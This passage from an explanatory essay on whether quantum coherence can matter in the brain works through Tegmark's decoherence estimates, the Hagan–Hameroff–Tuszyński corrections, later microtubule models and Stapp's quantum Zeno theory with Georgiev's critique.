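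The estimate has weaknesses, but none could change the conclusion that the superposition is destroyed long before a neuron finishes firing. Dividing the last formula by $N$ makes the time too short. Each displaced ion is disturbed mainly by its own neighbour, and one ion's coherence shrinks as $e^{-t^2/2\tau_1^2}$, where $\tau_1$ is about $10^{-13}$ seconds. Multiplying $N$ such factors shortens the time by $\sqrt N$, not $N$, which gives $10^{-16}$ seconds. Tegmark also uses the electric force between charges in empty space, and water can weaken that force by a factor of up to about 80. This would lengthen the ion-collision time by a factor of up to 6,400, again to about $10^{-16}$ seconds. A neuron takes $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ seconds to fire, at least a trillion times longer. Few people have disputed the result, and *Quantum Models of Mind* reports that even Hameroff and his co-authors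 accepted it for neurons in their reply to Tegmark.

### A signal in two places along a microtubule

Tegmark's second case comes from a model of electrical signals in microtubules. Each tubulin dimer has an electric dipole that can point either way along the tube. The boundary between a stretch of dipoles pointing one way and a stretch pointing the other is called a kink. It can travel along the tube at more than a metre a second, much as the boundary between fallen and standing dominoes moves along a row.

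Charge collects at the kink because the dipoles there change direction. In the model, 18 doubly charged calcium ions on each of the 13 columns contribute 468 electron charges. Reversing the polarisation doubles this to about 940, which Tegmark rounds to $10^3$.

Suppose that a kink is in a superposition of two places at least one tube diameter apart, $D = 24$ nanometres. Some ion in the surrounding fluid will be within about 26 nanometres of it, the tube's diameter plus the usual spacing between ions. The formula for nearby ions then applies, with both the distance to the ion and the separation set to $D$:

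$$\tau \sim \frac{D^2\sqrt{mkT}}{N g q^2}$$

The numbers are:

- $D^2 = (2.4\times10^{-8})^2 = 5.8\times10^{-16}$ square metres
- $\sqrt{mkT} = \sqrt{3.8\times10^{-26}\times4.3\times10^{-21}} = 1.3\times10^{-23}$ kilogram-metres per second
- $Ngq^2 = 10^3\times9.0\times10^9\times(1.6\times10^{-19})^2 = 2.3\times10^{-25}$ joule-metres

The result is about $3\times10^{-14}$ seconds, which Tegmark reports as $10^{-13}$. Dividing by $N$ is correct here because the kink's whole charge acts on the same ion.

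A kink takes about $5\times10^{-7}$ seconds to cross a short microtubule, roughly 15 million times the calculated decoherence time. Speech, thought and movement take $10^{-2}$ to 1 second, at least 300 billion times the decoherence time. At a metre a second, the kink moves $3\times10^{-14}$ metres before it decoheres, less than a thousandth of an atom's width. It would take 24 billionths of a second to move the 24 nanometres, so, like the firing neuron, it would decohere long before the two alternatives were that far apart.

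Tegmark left out collisions with water because supporters had argued that ordered water might be part of the quantum system. He also counted only the nearest ion, although about a thousand others are only slightly further away. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), by a group of sceptical physicists, likewise called the microtubule estimate conservative.

Earlier calculations by Nikolaos Mavromatos and Dimitri Nanopoulos were far more favourable to quantum theories. They concluded that superpositions in microtubules could last as long as a second, and supporters noticed that this matched the pace of human thought. But those calculations assumed that quantum gravity was the main source of decoherence. In a 1993 paper, Tegmark compared such estimates with the effects of ordinary disturbances. For a speck of dust or a bowling ball, air at normal pressure destroys coherence more than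 $10^{20}$ times faster than quantum gravity would. A calculation that ignores the ions and water in a cell would therefore greatly overestimate how long a superposition lasts.

Most people who believe that microtubules compute with quantum states accept that a time this short would make such computation impossible. *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation* (2025) argues for such computation but acknowledges that a few hundred femtoseconds would not be enough, because entanglement has to reach much further in a microtubule than in the light-harvesting proteins of algae. The dispute is over whether Tegmark calculated the right thing, since he considered travelling kinks and Orch OR needs superpositions of tubulin states. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński recalculated the time as $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ seconds in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*.

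### Surroundings with a memory

A more recent objection concerns how the surroundings behave over very short times. Dewan (2026), in *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media*, argues that Tegmark treated the environment as having no memory, as if each random push were unrelated to the one before. In a real cell, a push persists for some correlation time $\tau_c$. Coherence then falls slowly at first, in proportion to $t^2$, and Dewan derives a longer decoherence time:

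$$\tau_{\text{dec}} = \sqrt{\tau_T\,\tau_c}$$

where $\tau_T$ is the time without memory. In water, $\tau_c$ is only $10^{-14}$ to $10^{-13}$ seconds, so Dewan agrees that superpositions of neurons are irrelevant. Around microtubules it might be much longer, and he concludes that Tegmark's figure is no longer an upper limit there.

This criticism applies to the collision formulas that Tegmark used for neurons, but not to his microtubule calculation, in which coherence already falls as $e^{-t^2/2\tau^2}$. That calculation treats the nearby ion as fixed, which amounts to giving the environment an unlimited memory. Dewan is also wrong that his formula gives Tegmark's value as the memory time $\tau_c$ goes to zero, because $\sqrt{\tau_T\tau_c}$ goes to zero too. The formula can hold only if the memory time is much longer than $\tau_T$.

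Even if the formula did apply, it would not help much. Extending the decoherence time from $10^{-13}$ seconds to the $5\times10^{-7}$ seconds that a kink needs would require an environment with a memory of 2.5 seconds, and extending it to the 25 milliseconds of the original Orch OR would require a memory of about 200 years.

*The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* (2026) makes the more general point that a decoherence time describes a superposition left to itself, while everything in the brain interacts repeatedly with its surroundings, so the natural measure is the number of rounds of interaction. This is a fair point about engineered systems. A quantum computer can preserve information for much longer than its parts stay coherent if it detects and corrects errors many times within each part's decoherence time. In a microtubule with a decoherence time of $3\times10^{-14}$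 seconds, the corrections would have to happen faster than the atoms of a protein vibrate, and nobody has proposed a mechanism in the cell that could do this.

### Why chemistry survives

Chemical bonds survive in surroundings that locate a sodium ion in $10^{-14}$ seconds, even though a bond depends on an electron being shared between two atoms. Tegmark's classification explains why. His formulas neglect the object's own motion during the decoherence time, which is reasonable for an ion drifting across a membrane but not for an electron in a bond. The bond's lowest state is several electronvolts below the next, so its dynamical timescale, $\hbar$ divided by that energy, is about $10^{-16}$ seconds. This is much shorter than the time passing charges would take to disturb it, which puts the bond in the quantum row of the table. The energy gap is also more than a hundred times $kT$, so collisions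 cannot push the electron out of its shared state.

Tegmark's calculation therefore doesn't affect the chemistry claim. It covers only superpositions of ions on both sides of a membrane and of charged kinks in two places. His formulas depend on electric charge and distance, so they don't apply to nuclear spins, which can differ in direction without any charge moving.

Tegmark's result does not show that standard models of neurons are accurate. He claims only that quantum physics gives no reason to doubt them. *Indispensable Role of Quantum Theory in the Brain Dynamics* accepts that neurons cannot work as quantum computers, but denies that the brain must therefore be a classical neural network of the usual kind. Tegmark also notes that an individual neuron isn't a simple classical system, because it loses energy about as fast as it acts and pumps must constantly resupply it. He therefore looks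 for thought in lasting patterns of firing across many neurons. He compares these patterns to objects moving on the screen in a computer game, whose behaviour has little to do with the equations for the electronics underneath.

Some quantum randomness could also remain. Tegmark imagines a person making a snap decision to smile or frown. If a quantum event determines the choice, the brain starts to evolve into a superposition of both, and decoherence separates the alternatives as they form. The person experiences only one of them, and which one may be unpredictable. A simulation of the brain could reproduce this randomness with a random number generator.

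### Contact with neurons

Someone might still discover a part of the brain that stays coherent for a long time. Tegmark has a general argument that this would not make consciousness quantum. Suppose that a protected system is in the superposition $a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle$, and that it affects experience by making neurons fire in pattern $F_0$ or pattern $F_1$. After contact, the joint state is

$$a\,|0\rangle|F_0\rangle + b\,|1\rangle|F_1\rangle$$

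The neurons' surroundings distinguish $F_0$ from $F_1$ almost at once, and therefore also 0 from 1. The protected system then loses its coherence too, however well the rest of the brain shielded it. Tegmark concludes that because neurons decohere constantly, everything decoheres as soon as the system communicates with them to create an experience.

The argument depends on the premise that different experiences correspond to different firing patterns. Most neuroscientists would grant this, but Penrose and Hameroff don't. In Orch OR, experience occurs when a superposition in the microtubules collapses, and firing is a later effect. Zeh also doubts the premise in *The Problem of Conscious Observation in Quantum Mechanical Description*. He welcomes Tegmark's calculation as confirming his own conjecture about neurons, but suggests that neuronal activity may be almost as far from consciousness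 as the image on the retina. The physical carrier of consciousness might be some further system that has to interact with neurons to perceive their states, and Zeh leaves open whether that system is quantum.

People speak and press buttons by means of neurons, so any report of their experience has already passed through a system that decoheres. A theory that places experience outside that system has to explain why people's reports match their experience.

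Even if the premise is true, the argument shows only that coherence ends on contact, not that it did nothing beforehand. A quantum computer, for example, keeps a superposition isolated while it computes, and a measurement then destroys the superposition and yields an ordinary result. Zurek describes decoherence as both a threat to quantum computers and a necessary part of them. A protected system in the brain could likewise affect which neurons fire, which would make the signalling claim true. The system would have to stay isolated between contacts, which would be very hard in a brain where some of the roughly hundred billion neurons are firing at any moment. However, neurons could influence it in the meantime without destroying its coherence, as long as their own state didn't come to depend on whether the system was in state 0 or 1. The radio pulses of an MRI scanner steer nuclear spins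 in this way.

The thermal-noise objection also largely does not apply to theories in which consciousness causes collapse. *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (2021) describes the brain as a superposition of many alternatives that have already decohered, each of which may involve ordinary processing in neurons. Consciousness then selects among them. Such a theory needs no interference between a neuron's firing and resting states, and Stapp says the same of his own theory. Decoherence leaves every alternative in place, so Tegmark's calculation, even if accurate, cannot show what selects one of them.

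## Do the defenders' corrections to that calculation hold up?

Most of the corrections don't hold up. In their reply to Tegmark (online in 2000, *Physical Review E* in 2002), Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński raised the estimated decoherence time in microtubules from $10^{-13}$ seconds to between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$ seconds. With a protective gel around the microtubules, their estimate rose to between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-1}$ seconds, a range that includes the 25 milliseconds of the original Orch OR. They were right that Tegmark had analysed something other than Orch OR, and about some details of his calculation. But most of the increase comes from assuming that nothing in a tubulin moves further than about the width of an atomic nucleus. Their estimate also applies to a single tubulin, while Orch OR needs at least a billion.

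### The new formula

Hagan and colleagues object first that Tegmark took his travelling kink from a classical model of how microtubules might carry energy without loss, and that nobody had proposed putting it into a superposition. But the same reply cites an estimate by Mavromatos and Nanopoulos of $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ seconds for a quantum kink much like Tegmark's, so he did not invent the idea. Tegmark, for his part, has called Orch OR vague, according to Live Science's *Could Quantum Brain Effects Explain Consciousness?*

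They also object, correctly, that the units don't match in the step where Tegmark gave the kink a charge of about 940 electrons. The step is easy to correct. Each tubulin has a dipole moment of 337 debye along the tube (a debye is $3.3\times10^{-30}$ coulomb-metres). Dividing this by the tubulin's length of 8 nanometres, adding up the 13 columns and doubling the result gives a charge of about 23 electrons. With that charge, Tegmark's formula gives a decoherence time of $1.4\times10^{-12}$ seconds, which is about 40 times longer than before but still about 350,000 times shorter than the kink takes to cross a short microtubule.

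For a tubulin in a superposition of its own, Hagan and colleagues replace the charge with the dipole moment:

$$\tau \sim \frac{4\pi\epsilon_0\,\epsilon\,a^4\sqrt{mkT}}{3\,q_e\,p\,s}$$

Here $a$ is the distance to the nearest ion, $m$ the ion's mass, $q_e$ the electron's charge, $p$ the dipole moment and $s$ the distance between the two superposed positions. The dielectric constant $\epsilon$ is the factor by which the surroundings weaken electric forces. They set $a$ at 14 nanometres, $p$ at 337 debye and $\epsilon$ at 10. With $s$ at 10 femtometres and a sodium ion at body temperature:

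- The numerator is $10\times1.1\times10^{-10}\times(1.4\times10^{-8})^4\times1.3\times10^{-23} = 5.5\times10^{-64}$.
- The denominator is $3\times1.6\times10^{-19}\times1.1\times10^{-27}\times10^{-14} = 5.4\times10^{-60}$.

The result is $10^{-4}$ seconds. It depends heavily on $s$:

| Separation $s$ | Decoherence time from the formula |
|---|---|
| 1 femtometre | $10^{-3}$ seconds |
| 10 femtometres | $10^{-4}$ seconds |
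| 100 femtometres | $10^{-5}$ seconds |
| 0.2 nanometres | $5\times10^{-9}$ seconds |
| 24 nanometres (Tegmark's value) | $4\times10^{-11}$ seconds |

Tegmark's formula gave a decoherence time of $3\times10^{-14}$ seconds. Replacing the charge with a dipole and moving the ion to 14 nanometres lengthens this by a factor of about 130, and including the dielectric constant lengthens it by another factor of 10. Reducing the superposition separation from 24 nanometres to 10 femtometres has by far the largest effect, a factor of 2.4 million.

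### How far does a tubulin move?

Hagan and colleagues based the tiny separation on Penrose's collapse rule, under which moving a nucleus farther than its own width adds little gravitational energy.

A shift of one nuclear width may be enough for gravity, but the theory the defenders were defending involves a larger one. They describe a change of shape that moves the protein by about a tenth of the radius of one of its halves, or 0.2 nanometres. The decoherence time is inversely proportional to the shift, $s$, so the larger distance makes it much shorter. At 0.2 nanometres the formula gives 5 billionths of a second.

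In the present version of Orch OR, the nuclei move by only a few femtometres, but the electrons shift by about a nanometre. The dipole formula omits the electron shift because it treats the tubulin as a rigid object whose two alternatives differ only in position. Tegmark's formula for charges can include it. For one electron moved by a nanometre, with the 14 nanometres and the dielectric constant of 10 that Hagan and colleagues prefer, that formula gives a decoherence time of $1.5\times10^{-9}$ seconds, about 70,000 times shorter than their upper figure.

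When tubulin splits its fuel molecule, GTP, it changes shape and its dipole moment turns by about 27 degrees, according to *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation*. This changes the electric field as much as moving one electron 17 nanometres would, and shortens the decoherence time to about $10^{-10}$ seconds.

Suppose, though, that the whole protein did shift by 10 femtometres and nothing else changed. A collision with a single water molecule would almost never reveal so small a difference. The molecule's quantum wavelength is about 0.03 nanometres, 3,000 times the shift, so by Tegmark's scattering formula one collision removes only about one part in 18 million of the coherence. But a tubulin's outer face, roughly 40 square nanometres, takes something like $10^{14}$ hits a second, so the coherence lasts about $10^{-7}$ seconds. Hagan and colleagues are right that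 a femtometre shift is hard to detect, but in a crowded environment the number of collisions makes up for the small effect of each one.

### Where the nearest ion is

The formula's distance $a$, 14 nanometres, is measured from the axis of the tube to an ion just outside it. Tegmark had mistakenly counted the tube's whole diameter instead of its radius, so the correction is right for a kink that extends all the way round. It is wrong for a single tubulin, which sits in the wall about 11 nanometres from the axis, because an ion just outside the wall is only about 3 nanometres from the tubulin's centre. The decoherence time varies as $a^4$, so using 3 nanometres would shorten it about 500 times. The exact factor is unreliable, because the dipole formula assumes that the ion is further away than the distance between the tubulin's own charges, which is up to 8 nanometres.

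Hagan and colleagues also treat a layer of ions that gathers around the tubulin as a shield, because it screens the tubulin's charge within 0.6 to 1 nanometre. Tegmark had already explained that he ignored screening because the nearest particles, which do the screening, also cause most of the decoherence. An ion that moves to balance a tubulin's charge has responded to where that charge is. The same applies to the dielectric constant, because water weakens an electric field by turning its molecules towards the source. A value of 10 is modest compared with 80 for pure water, but it measures protection from distant ions, and we can infer little from it about the decoherence caused by the water itself.

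Two further choices lengthen the calculated time. The dipole moment of 337 debye is only the component along the tube. Ions surround a tubulin on several sides, so the whole moment of 1,714 debye matters, and using it would make the time about five times shorter. The dipole formula also omits tubulin's net charge, which is about −10 elementary charges without its flexible tail. The surrounding ions cancel some of this charge's effect, but only by responding to it.

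### The temperature complaint

Both formulas contain $\sqrt{kT}$ in the numerator, so the calculated decoherence time shortens as the temperature falls and reaches zero at absolute zero. Experimenters find the opposite, which is why they cool quantum devices. Hagan and colleagues conclude that Tegmark's reasoning must be unsound, and Salari and colleagues made the same objection in 2010.

Tegmark's formula oddly gives faster decoherence at lower temperatures because he cautiously used the smallest possible uncertainty for the nearby ion's position, which grows as the ion cools. This minimum is about 0.008 nanometres at body temperature, but a real ion in warm fluid could be anywhere within several nanometres. The true decoherence time at body temperature is therefore shorter than Tegmark's, so his choice favours the defenders.

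In *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004), Luiz Pinguelli Rosa and Jean Faber found that the formula fails once the ion's quantum spread exceeds its distance from the microtubule. Beyond that point, the decoherence time grows as the temperature falls, as it should. For a sodium ion 14 nanometres away, this happens at about a ten-thousandth of a degree above absolute zero. Between 300 and 310 kelvin, the formula's $\sqrt{T}$ factor changes by less than 2 per cent. Hagan and colleagues acknowledge that they kept the same factor in their own formula, so if the complaint about it ruled out Tegmark's figure, it would rule out theirs too.

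Tegmark's derivation holds only if the coherence disappears before the ion has moved appreciably. Hagan and colleagues also point out that their longer times violate this condition, and they count this as a flaw in his approach. But his $10^{-13}$ seconds satisfies the condition, so the violation undermines their figure of $10^{-4}$ seconds. In that time a sodium ion drifts nearly a micrometre, some sixty times its supposed distance from the microtubule.

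What matters then is the whole difference an ion makes by being nearby or far away. For a dipole shifted by 10 femtometres, with an ion at 14 nanometres, the energy of the two alternatives differs by

$$\delta E \approx \frac{2\,q_e\,p\,s}{4\pi\epsilon_0\,\epsilon\,a^3} \approx 1.2\times10^{-27}\ \text{joules}$$

and $\hbar/\delta E$ is about $10^{-7}$ seconds. This is a thousand times shorter than their upper figure and close to the estimate from water collisions, even with all their other assumptions in place.

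### From one tubulin to a billion

Hagan and colleagues use the dipole moment of one tubulin in their formula. In a footnote to the same paper, they estimate that a collapse after 500 milliseconds requires $10^9$ tubulins, spread across about a thousand neurons if a tenth of the tubulin takes part, but they never combine this number with the dipole moment.

Because the tubulins share one superposition, $N$ of them lose coherence sooner than one does. Their coherence lasts $1/\sqrt N$ as long if each has one slow neighbouring ion, and $1/N$ as long if the disturbances are random collisions. The table starts from a coherence time of $10^{-4}$ seconds for one tubulin.

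| Time until collapse | Tubulins needed | Coherence lasts, by the $\sqrt N$ rule | Coherence lasts, by the $N$ rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 milliseconds | $10^9$ | $3\times10^{-9}$ seconds | $10^{-13}$ seconds |
| 25 milliseconds | $2\times10^{10}$ | $7\times10^{-10}$ seconds | $5\times10^{-15}$ seconds |
| $10^{-7}$ seconds | $5\times10^{15}$ | $1.4\times10^{-12}$ seconds | $2\times10^{-20}$ seconds |

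For a billion tubulins, the $N$ rule happens to give Tegmark's $10^{-13}$ seconds. The $\sqrt N$ rule overestimates how long the superposition lasts on these timescales, because the ions move. Even under that rule, the superposition ends about 35 million times too soon for a collapse after 25 milliseconds, and 70,000 times too soon for the fast version of the theory. For it to last long enough under the $\sqrt N$ rule, a single tubulin would have to stay coherent for 7 seconds in the fast version and for about an hour in the 25-millisecond version.

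If the calculation starts from the $10^{-1}$ seconds that Hagan and colleagues expect inside a gel, the shortfall drops to a factor of about 35,000 at 25 milliseconds and about 70 in the fast version. The corrected figures come no closer than this, even with every favourable assumption made at once.

A superposition of this size must also extend across many neurons. Koch and Hepp (2006), in *Quantum mechanics in the brain*, asked whether the enormous computing power of ordinary neurons leaves any scope for quantum computation. They argued that the two processes by which neurons communicate, the release of transmitter at a synapse and the electrical impulse, destroy coherent states, because each involves thousands of ions or molecules coupled by diffusion or by a membrane voltage that extends over tens of micrometres. Firing neurons can therefore exchange only classical information. Live Science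 quotes them as saying that the difficulty of building quantum computers even in the laboratory "paints a desolate picture" for the brain.

Orch OR relies on gap junctions or some unexplained entanglement at a distance, rather than synapses, to spread its superpositions between neurons. Correcting the figure for one microtubule doesn't support either mechanism.

### Gel, ordered water and metabolic energy

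The step from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-1}$ seconds depends on the gel that Orch OR places around microtubules while they compute. Hagan and colleagues describe the gel as linked filaments of the protein actin. They suppose that it holds the ions that would disturb the microtubules hundreds of nanometres away, so they multiply the decoherence time by a thousand. Their formula gives a factor of ten thousand for a tenfold increase in $a$, so they understate their case.

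But a gel is mostly water with salt dissolved in it. A neuron contains about 140 millimoles of potassium per litre, so a cylinder 140 nanometres in radius and a micrometre long holds about five million potassium ions. The gel would have to keep out practically all of them, which it could not do, because each tubulin's negative charge needs positive ions nearby to balance it.

Hagan and colleagues cite evidence of rapid gelation from axon terminals, where it accompanies transmitter release, and from dendritic spines, the small outgrowths that receive many of a neuron's inputs. This evidence shows that actin changes quickly at synapses. Orch OR requires the same change around bundles of microtubules in the neuron's body and main branches, about 40 times a second in the original version, and Hagan and colleagues cite no observation of that.

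The evidence for ordered water is stronger, but only close to a surface. Neutron scattering shows several ordered layers of water molecules on the surfaces of the cell's scaffolding, and a few partly ordered layers beyond. Since a water molecule is about 0.3 nanometres across, the ordered region extends a few nanometres at most. Tegmark's microtubule figure already leaves out collisions with water, so ordering the water doesn't change it.

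The other proposed protection is energy from GTP, which Hagan and colleagues suggest could sustain coherence in microtubules as a pump does in a laser. Like Fröhlich's pumped vibrations, this would not preserve a superposition of two arrangements.

The energy isn't available either. Each tubulin would have to split at least one GTP every $10^{-4}$ seconds to keep up with a decoherence time of that length. For a neuron with ten million tubulins, this takes about 8 billionths of a watt, forty times the neuron's whole energy supply. A tubulin normally splits its GTP once, around the time it joins a microtubule, so the stable microtubules that Orch OR favours use very little GTP.

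Hagan and colleagues add that error correction might run around the microtubule along its helical pathways while the computation runs lengthwise, but they don't identify anything in the cell that would detect or reverse an error.

### A compromise between the two sides

Rosa and Faber also recalculated the decoherence time. They accepted the dipole formula but kept distances of the size Tegmark had used, and got about $10^{-10}$ seconds, which matches neither side's estimate. A table in their paper lists $10^{-16}$ seconds for the dipole case, which must be a mistake, since their inputs give $4\times10^{-11}$.

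They conclude that decoherence happens too quickly for gravitational collapse to occur. For a water drop about a hundredth of a millimetre in size, they cite a gravitational collapse time of a millionth of a second and a decoherence time of $10^{-23}$ seconds. They still propose a quantum account of the brain, in which a coherent state grows while some mechanism such as Fröhlich's isolates it. When the state reaches a critical size, the environment causes it to decohere, and this decoherence produces consciousness.

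The proposal avoids the problem that gravitational collapse is slower than decoherence. But as Rosa and Faber recognise, it also removes Penrose's reason for turning to quantum physics, because ordinary decoherence contains nothing non-computable. The coherent state must still stay isolated while it grows, and they don't calculate how long that takes. Decoherence also happens in every glass of water, so the theory would have to explain what is special about decoherence in the brain.

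### Later calculations

In *A primary model of decoherence in neuronal microtubules*, Xiang, Tang and Yan tried to describe a tubulin's surroundings more realistically. They made two of the changes that Hagan and colleagues had called for, treating the tubulin as a dipole and allowing for screening by water, and modelled the cell fluid as a plasma whose ions oscillate together. According to *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation*, a single tubulin in this model loses its coherence in 1 to 100 femtoseconds, no longer than the time Tegmark calculated for a kink.

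In that paper, the physicists Mavromatos, Nanopoulos and Andreas Mershin accept this range for a tubulin in ordinary surroundings, although they believe in quantum computation in microtubules. Their own estimate of $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ seconds requires the ordered water inside the tube to act as a cavity, like the mirrored boxes in which physicists trap light. They propose that in a layer 1 to 2 nanometres thick along the inner wall, electric forces between water and tubulin outweigh all outside disturbances, so the only remaining loss is the leakage of the water's collective vibrations through the wall.

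The cavity would lengthen the coherence time at least a millionfold, so the correction depends on whether the cavity exists. Mavromatos and his co-authors propose a test: tubulins in a cavity should absorb light at two nearby frequencies instead of one, an effect called Rabi splitting. Even if the test succeeds, a microsecond of coherence is 25,000 times too short for a gravitational collapse after 25 milliseconds, and they don't rely on gravitational collapse.

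Naskar and Joarder (2023), in *Quantum decoherence in Microtubules*, start from the early Orch OR picture, in which an electron sits in one of two pockets of a tubulin. When the surroundings are a large collection of vibrating particles at body temperature, the coherence shrinks as

$$e^{-\pi C_0 kT\,t/\hbar}$$

where $C_0$ measures the strength of the coupling. The decoherence time is therefore about $8\times10^{-15}$ seconds divided by $C_0$. They print $1.6\times10^{-21}$ seconds multiplied by $C_0$, apparently after a slip with units. They leave the value of $C_0$ to future work, but it would have to be below about $3\times10^{-13}$ for even one tubulin to last 25 milliseconds.

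In a second model, where the surroundings consist of spins, the superposition can survive indefinitely if the electron tunnels between the pockets much more strongly than the spins disturb it. The electron is then shared between the pockets, much as in a chemical bond. But a tubulin in this state doesn't settle into either alternative, so it could hardly store the 0s and 1s of a computation. Naskar and Joarder also give no measured tunnelling strength for tubulin.

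Dewan's argument, which relies on an environment with memory, has a similar gap. His simulations confirm the square-root law, but in units that leave out the actual sizes of the forces and times, and he gives no measurement of how long a microtubule's surroundings retain their memory.

The longest coherence times in recent work are for a different quantum state. In *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks*, Gassab, Pusuluk and Craddock (2026) simulated a single ultraviolet excitation shared among the eight tryptophans of one tubulin, an optical effect that experimenters have begun to measure. Most of the coherence disappeared within a nanosecond in the arrangement that radiates fastest, but coherence and entanglement persisted for at least 80 nanoseconds in the one that radiates most slowly.

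These simulations count only the energy lost as light and leave out the constant movement of protein and water. In light-harvesting proteins at room temperature, that movement destroys the coherence of excitations within tens of femtoseconds, so the nanosecond figures are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate. Gassab, Pusuluk and Craddock don't assume that neurons compute with such excitations. Even a longer-lived excitation wouldn't provide what Orch OR needs, which is a superposition of displaced nuclei in billions of tubulins.

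## Could quantum effects matter in the brain without lasting coherence?

Several theorists accept that superpositions in the brain decohere almost at once. In Stapp's theory, the mind acts on what remains after decoherence. The physicist Friedrich Beck and the neurophysiologist John Eccles relied on a quantum event that takes less than a trillionth of a second. Others hold that consciousness collapses quantum states, which requires no coherence inside neurons. Tegmark's figures don't directly contradict any of these ideas, though decoherence is a serious problem for Stapp.

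### The mind's yes-or-no questions

Stapp's argument begins with the calcium ions that trigger the release of neurotransmitter. When an impulse reaches a nerve ending, these ions enter through channels about a nanometre wide and travel some 50 nanometres to the release site. Confining an ion to the channel makes its velocity uncertain by about a 300th of its thermal velocity. Over 50 nanometres, its position becomes uncertain by about 0.17 nanometres, roughly the size of the ion. Stapp concludes that the brain evolves into a superposition of releasing the transmitter and not releasing it, and that the same happens at every active nerve ending. Ordinary diffusion scatters the ion much more widely than this, but Stapp needs only to show that physics does not fix a single outcome.

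In his reply to Tegmark, Stapp agrees that the surroundings quickly turn this superposition into a mixture of nearly classical brain states. He even puts the decoherence time at $10^{-23}$ seconds, shorter than any of Tegmark's published figures. But the mixture still contains every alternative, and in his theory the mind reduces it as follows.

1. The brain produces a mixture $S$ of possible states, many of them with different plans of action.
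2. Some possible experience, such as the intention to lift an arm, fits the largest share of the mixture. The mind may consent to ask whether this experience will occur.
3. Nature answers yes or no at random, with the usual quantum probabilities. A yes removes every brain state that is incompatible with the experience, and a no removes the compatible ones.
4. By making an effort, the person can ask the same question again and again in rapid succession, which holds the brain in the state it is already in.

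If $P$ is the operation that keeps only the compatible states, a yes changes $S$ into $PSP$ and a no changes it into $(1-P)S(1-P)$. The average effect of asking, before anyone knows the answer, is

$$S \rightarrow PSP + (1-P)\,S\,(1-P)$$

Stapp calls decoherence constructive in his theory because it separates the brain's state into distinct, nearly classical patterns. He adds that decoherence does not fully determine which alternatives are possible, so the observer's experience has to finish determining them.

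### Holding a state in place

The fourth step relies on the quantum Zeno effect, named after the Greek philosopher who argued that motion is impossible. Take the ammonia molecule again, with its nitrogen atom up, and suppose that the atom would tunnel to the down position in a time $T$ if left alone. The probability that it is still up after a time $t$ is

$$p(t) = \cos^2\!\left(\frac{\pi t}{2T}\right) \approx 1 - \left(\frac{\pi t}{2T}\right)^2 \quad \text{for small } t$$

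The loss grows with the square of the time. Halving the interval between measurements therefore cuts the loss per interval to a quarter while only doubling the number of intervals. If an experimenter checks the position $N$ times at equal intervals up to $T$, the probability of finding the atom up every time is

$$\left[\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2N}\right)\right]^N \approx 1-\frac{\pi^2}{4N}$$

In the quantum Zeno effect, repeated checks can keep a quantum system from changing state. Suppose a system would switch completely to another state if left alone. The chance of finding it in its original state at every check is zero with a single check at the end, 78 per cent with 10 evenly spaced checks, and nearly 98 per cent with 100. Wayne Itano and colleagues demonstrated the effect in the laboratory in 1990.

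Stapp identifies this with the effort of paying attention. He quotes the psychologist William James, who wrote that effort keeps a thought in mind that would otherwise slip away. He thinks his theory also fits experiments on attention, which suggest that the brain perceives many things in parallel but selects actions one at a time. Stapp attributes the parallel perception to the Schrödinger equation and the one-at-a-time selection to collapse. He doesn't claim that a classical model couldn't explain the results equally well, and a computer with many sensors and one set of motors would show the same pattern.

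### Do the surroundings ask first?

Stapp (2000), in *Decoherence, Quantum Zeno Effect, and the Efficacy of Mental Effort*, argues that decoherence does not weaken the quantum Zeno effect. The effect does not come from interference between the alternatives, he reasons, so it also works on a mixture. He has also called it "itself a decoherence effect", which is true but creates a problem for his argument.

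Suppose that the surroundings already record whether the brain is in the chosen state, once every $\tau$ seconds. Each interval costs $(\pi\tau/2T)^2$, and there are $t/\tau$ intervals in a time $t$, so for small losses the total is

$$\frac{t}{\tau}\left(\frac{\pi\tau}{2T}\right)^2 = \frac{\pi^2\tau}{4T^2}\,t$$

This loss is proportional to $t$ rather than $t^2$, so splitting an interval in half leaves the total loss unchanged, and asking more often no longer helps. With Tegmark's microtubule figure of $10^{-13}$ seconds and a question from the mind every millisecond, the surroundings record the answer ten billion times between questions. Stapp's derivation does not show this because it treats the brain as isolated between questions.

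In *Monte Carlo simulation of quantum Zeno effect in the brain*, Georgiev (2014) argues that the mind's questions have no lasting effect, whichever property they concern. If the mind asks about the same property that the surroundings record, the mixture contains no coherence for the question to remove, so asking leaves $S$ unchanged. If it asks about a different property, the surroundings undo the effect.

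Georgiev simulated the second case with an electron that can sit in any of three positions in the voltage sensor of an ion channel. Without surroundings, repeated questions about the electron's position could hold it in place. In one run it stayed in its first position for 19 intervals before it jumped. He then added surroundings that record the electron's energy. Once per decoherence time, the electron now landed in one of the three positions at random, however often the mind asked. The chance of finding it in the starting position 24 times in a row was below one in a billion.

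Stapp objected that an earlier version of the argument used a system with two states, which he considered too simple to stand for a brain, and that it left out collapse. Georgiev answers with a theorem for any number of states. Entropy measures how mixed a state is, from zero for a single quantum state up to $\ln n$ for an even mixture of $n$ states. When the state is averaged over the possible answers, a question can raise its entropy or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Collapse leaves the brain in one definite state each time, but with the same odds as before, so Georgiev compares relying on it to planning to become a millionaire by buying a lottery ticket.

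The case in which the mind is redundant seems more realistic, because collisions in the brain mainly record where things are, and Stapp describes the mixture as one of nearly classical patterns. Georgiev allows one exception, a part of the brain whose states the surroundings do not disturb. The theory would then depend on the long-lived coherence it was meant to do without.

### Who chooses the question?

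Even if the effect survived, the theory would lack a rule for when the mind consents to ask. Stapp acknowledges that no known law of physics governs these choices and leaves the matter to future research. Donald (2003), in *On the Work of Henry P. Stapp*, agrees with him that the brain is a mixture of nearly classical states, but objects strongly to this gap. If ordinary neurons make the choice, each alternative in the mixture contains its own neurons with their own firing pattern. A difference of $10^{-5}$ seconds in when one neuron fires is enough to separate two alternatives, and then neither can affect the other. No neuron can therefore survey the mixture and choose from it.

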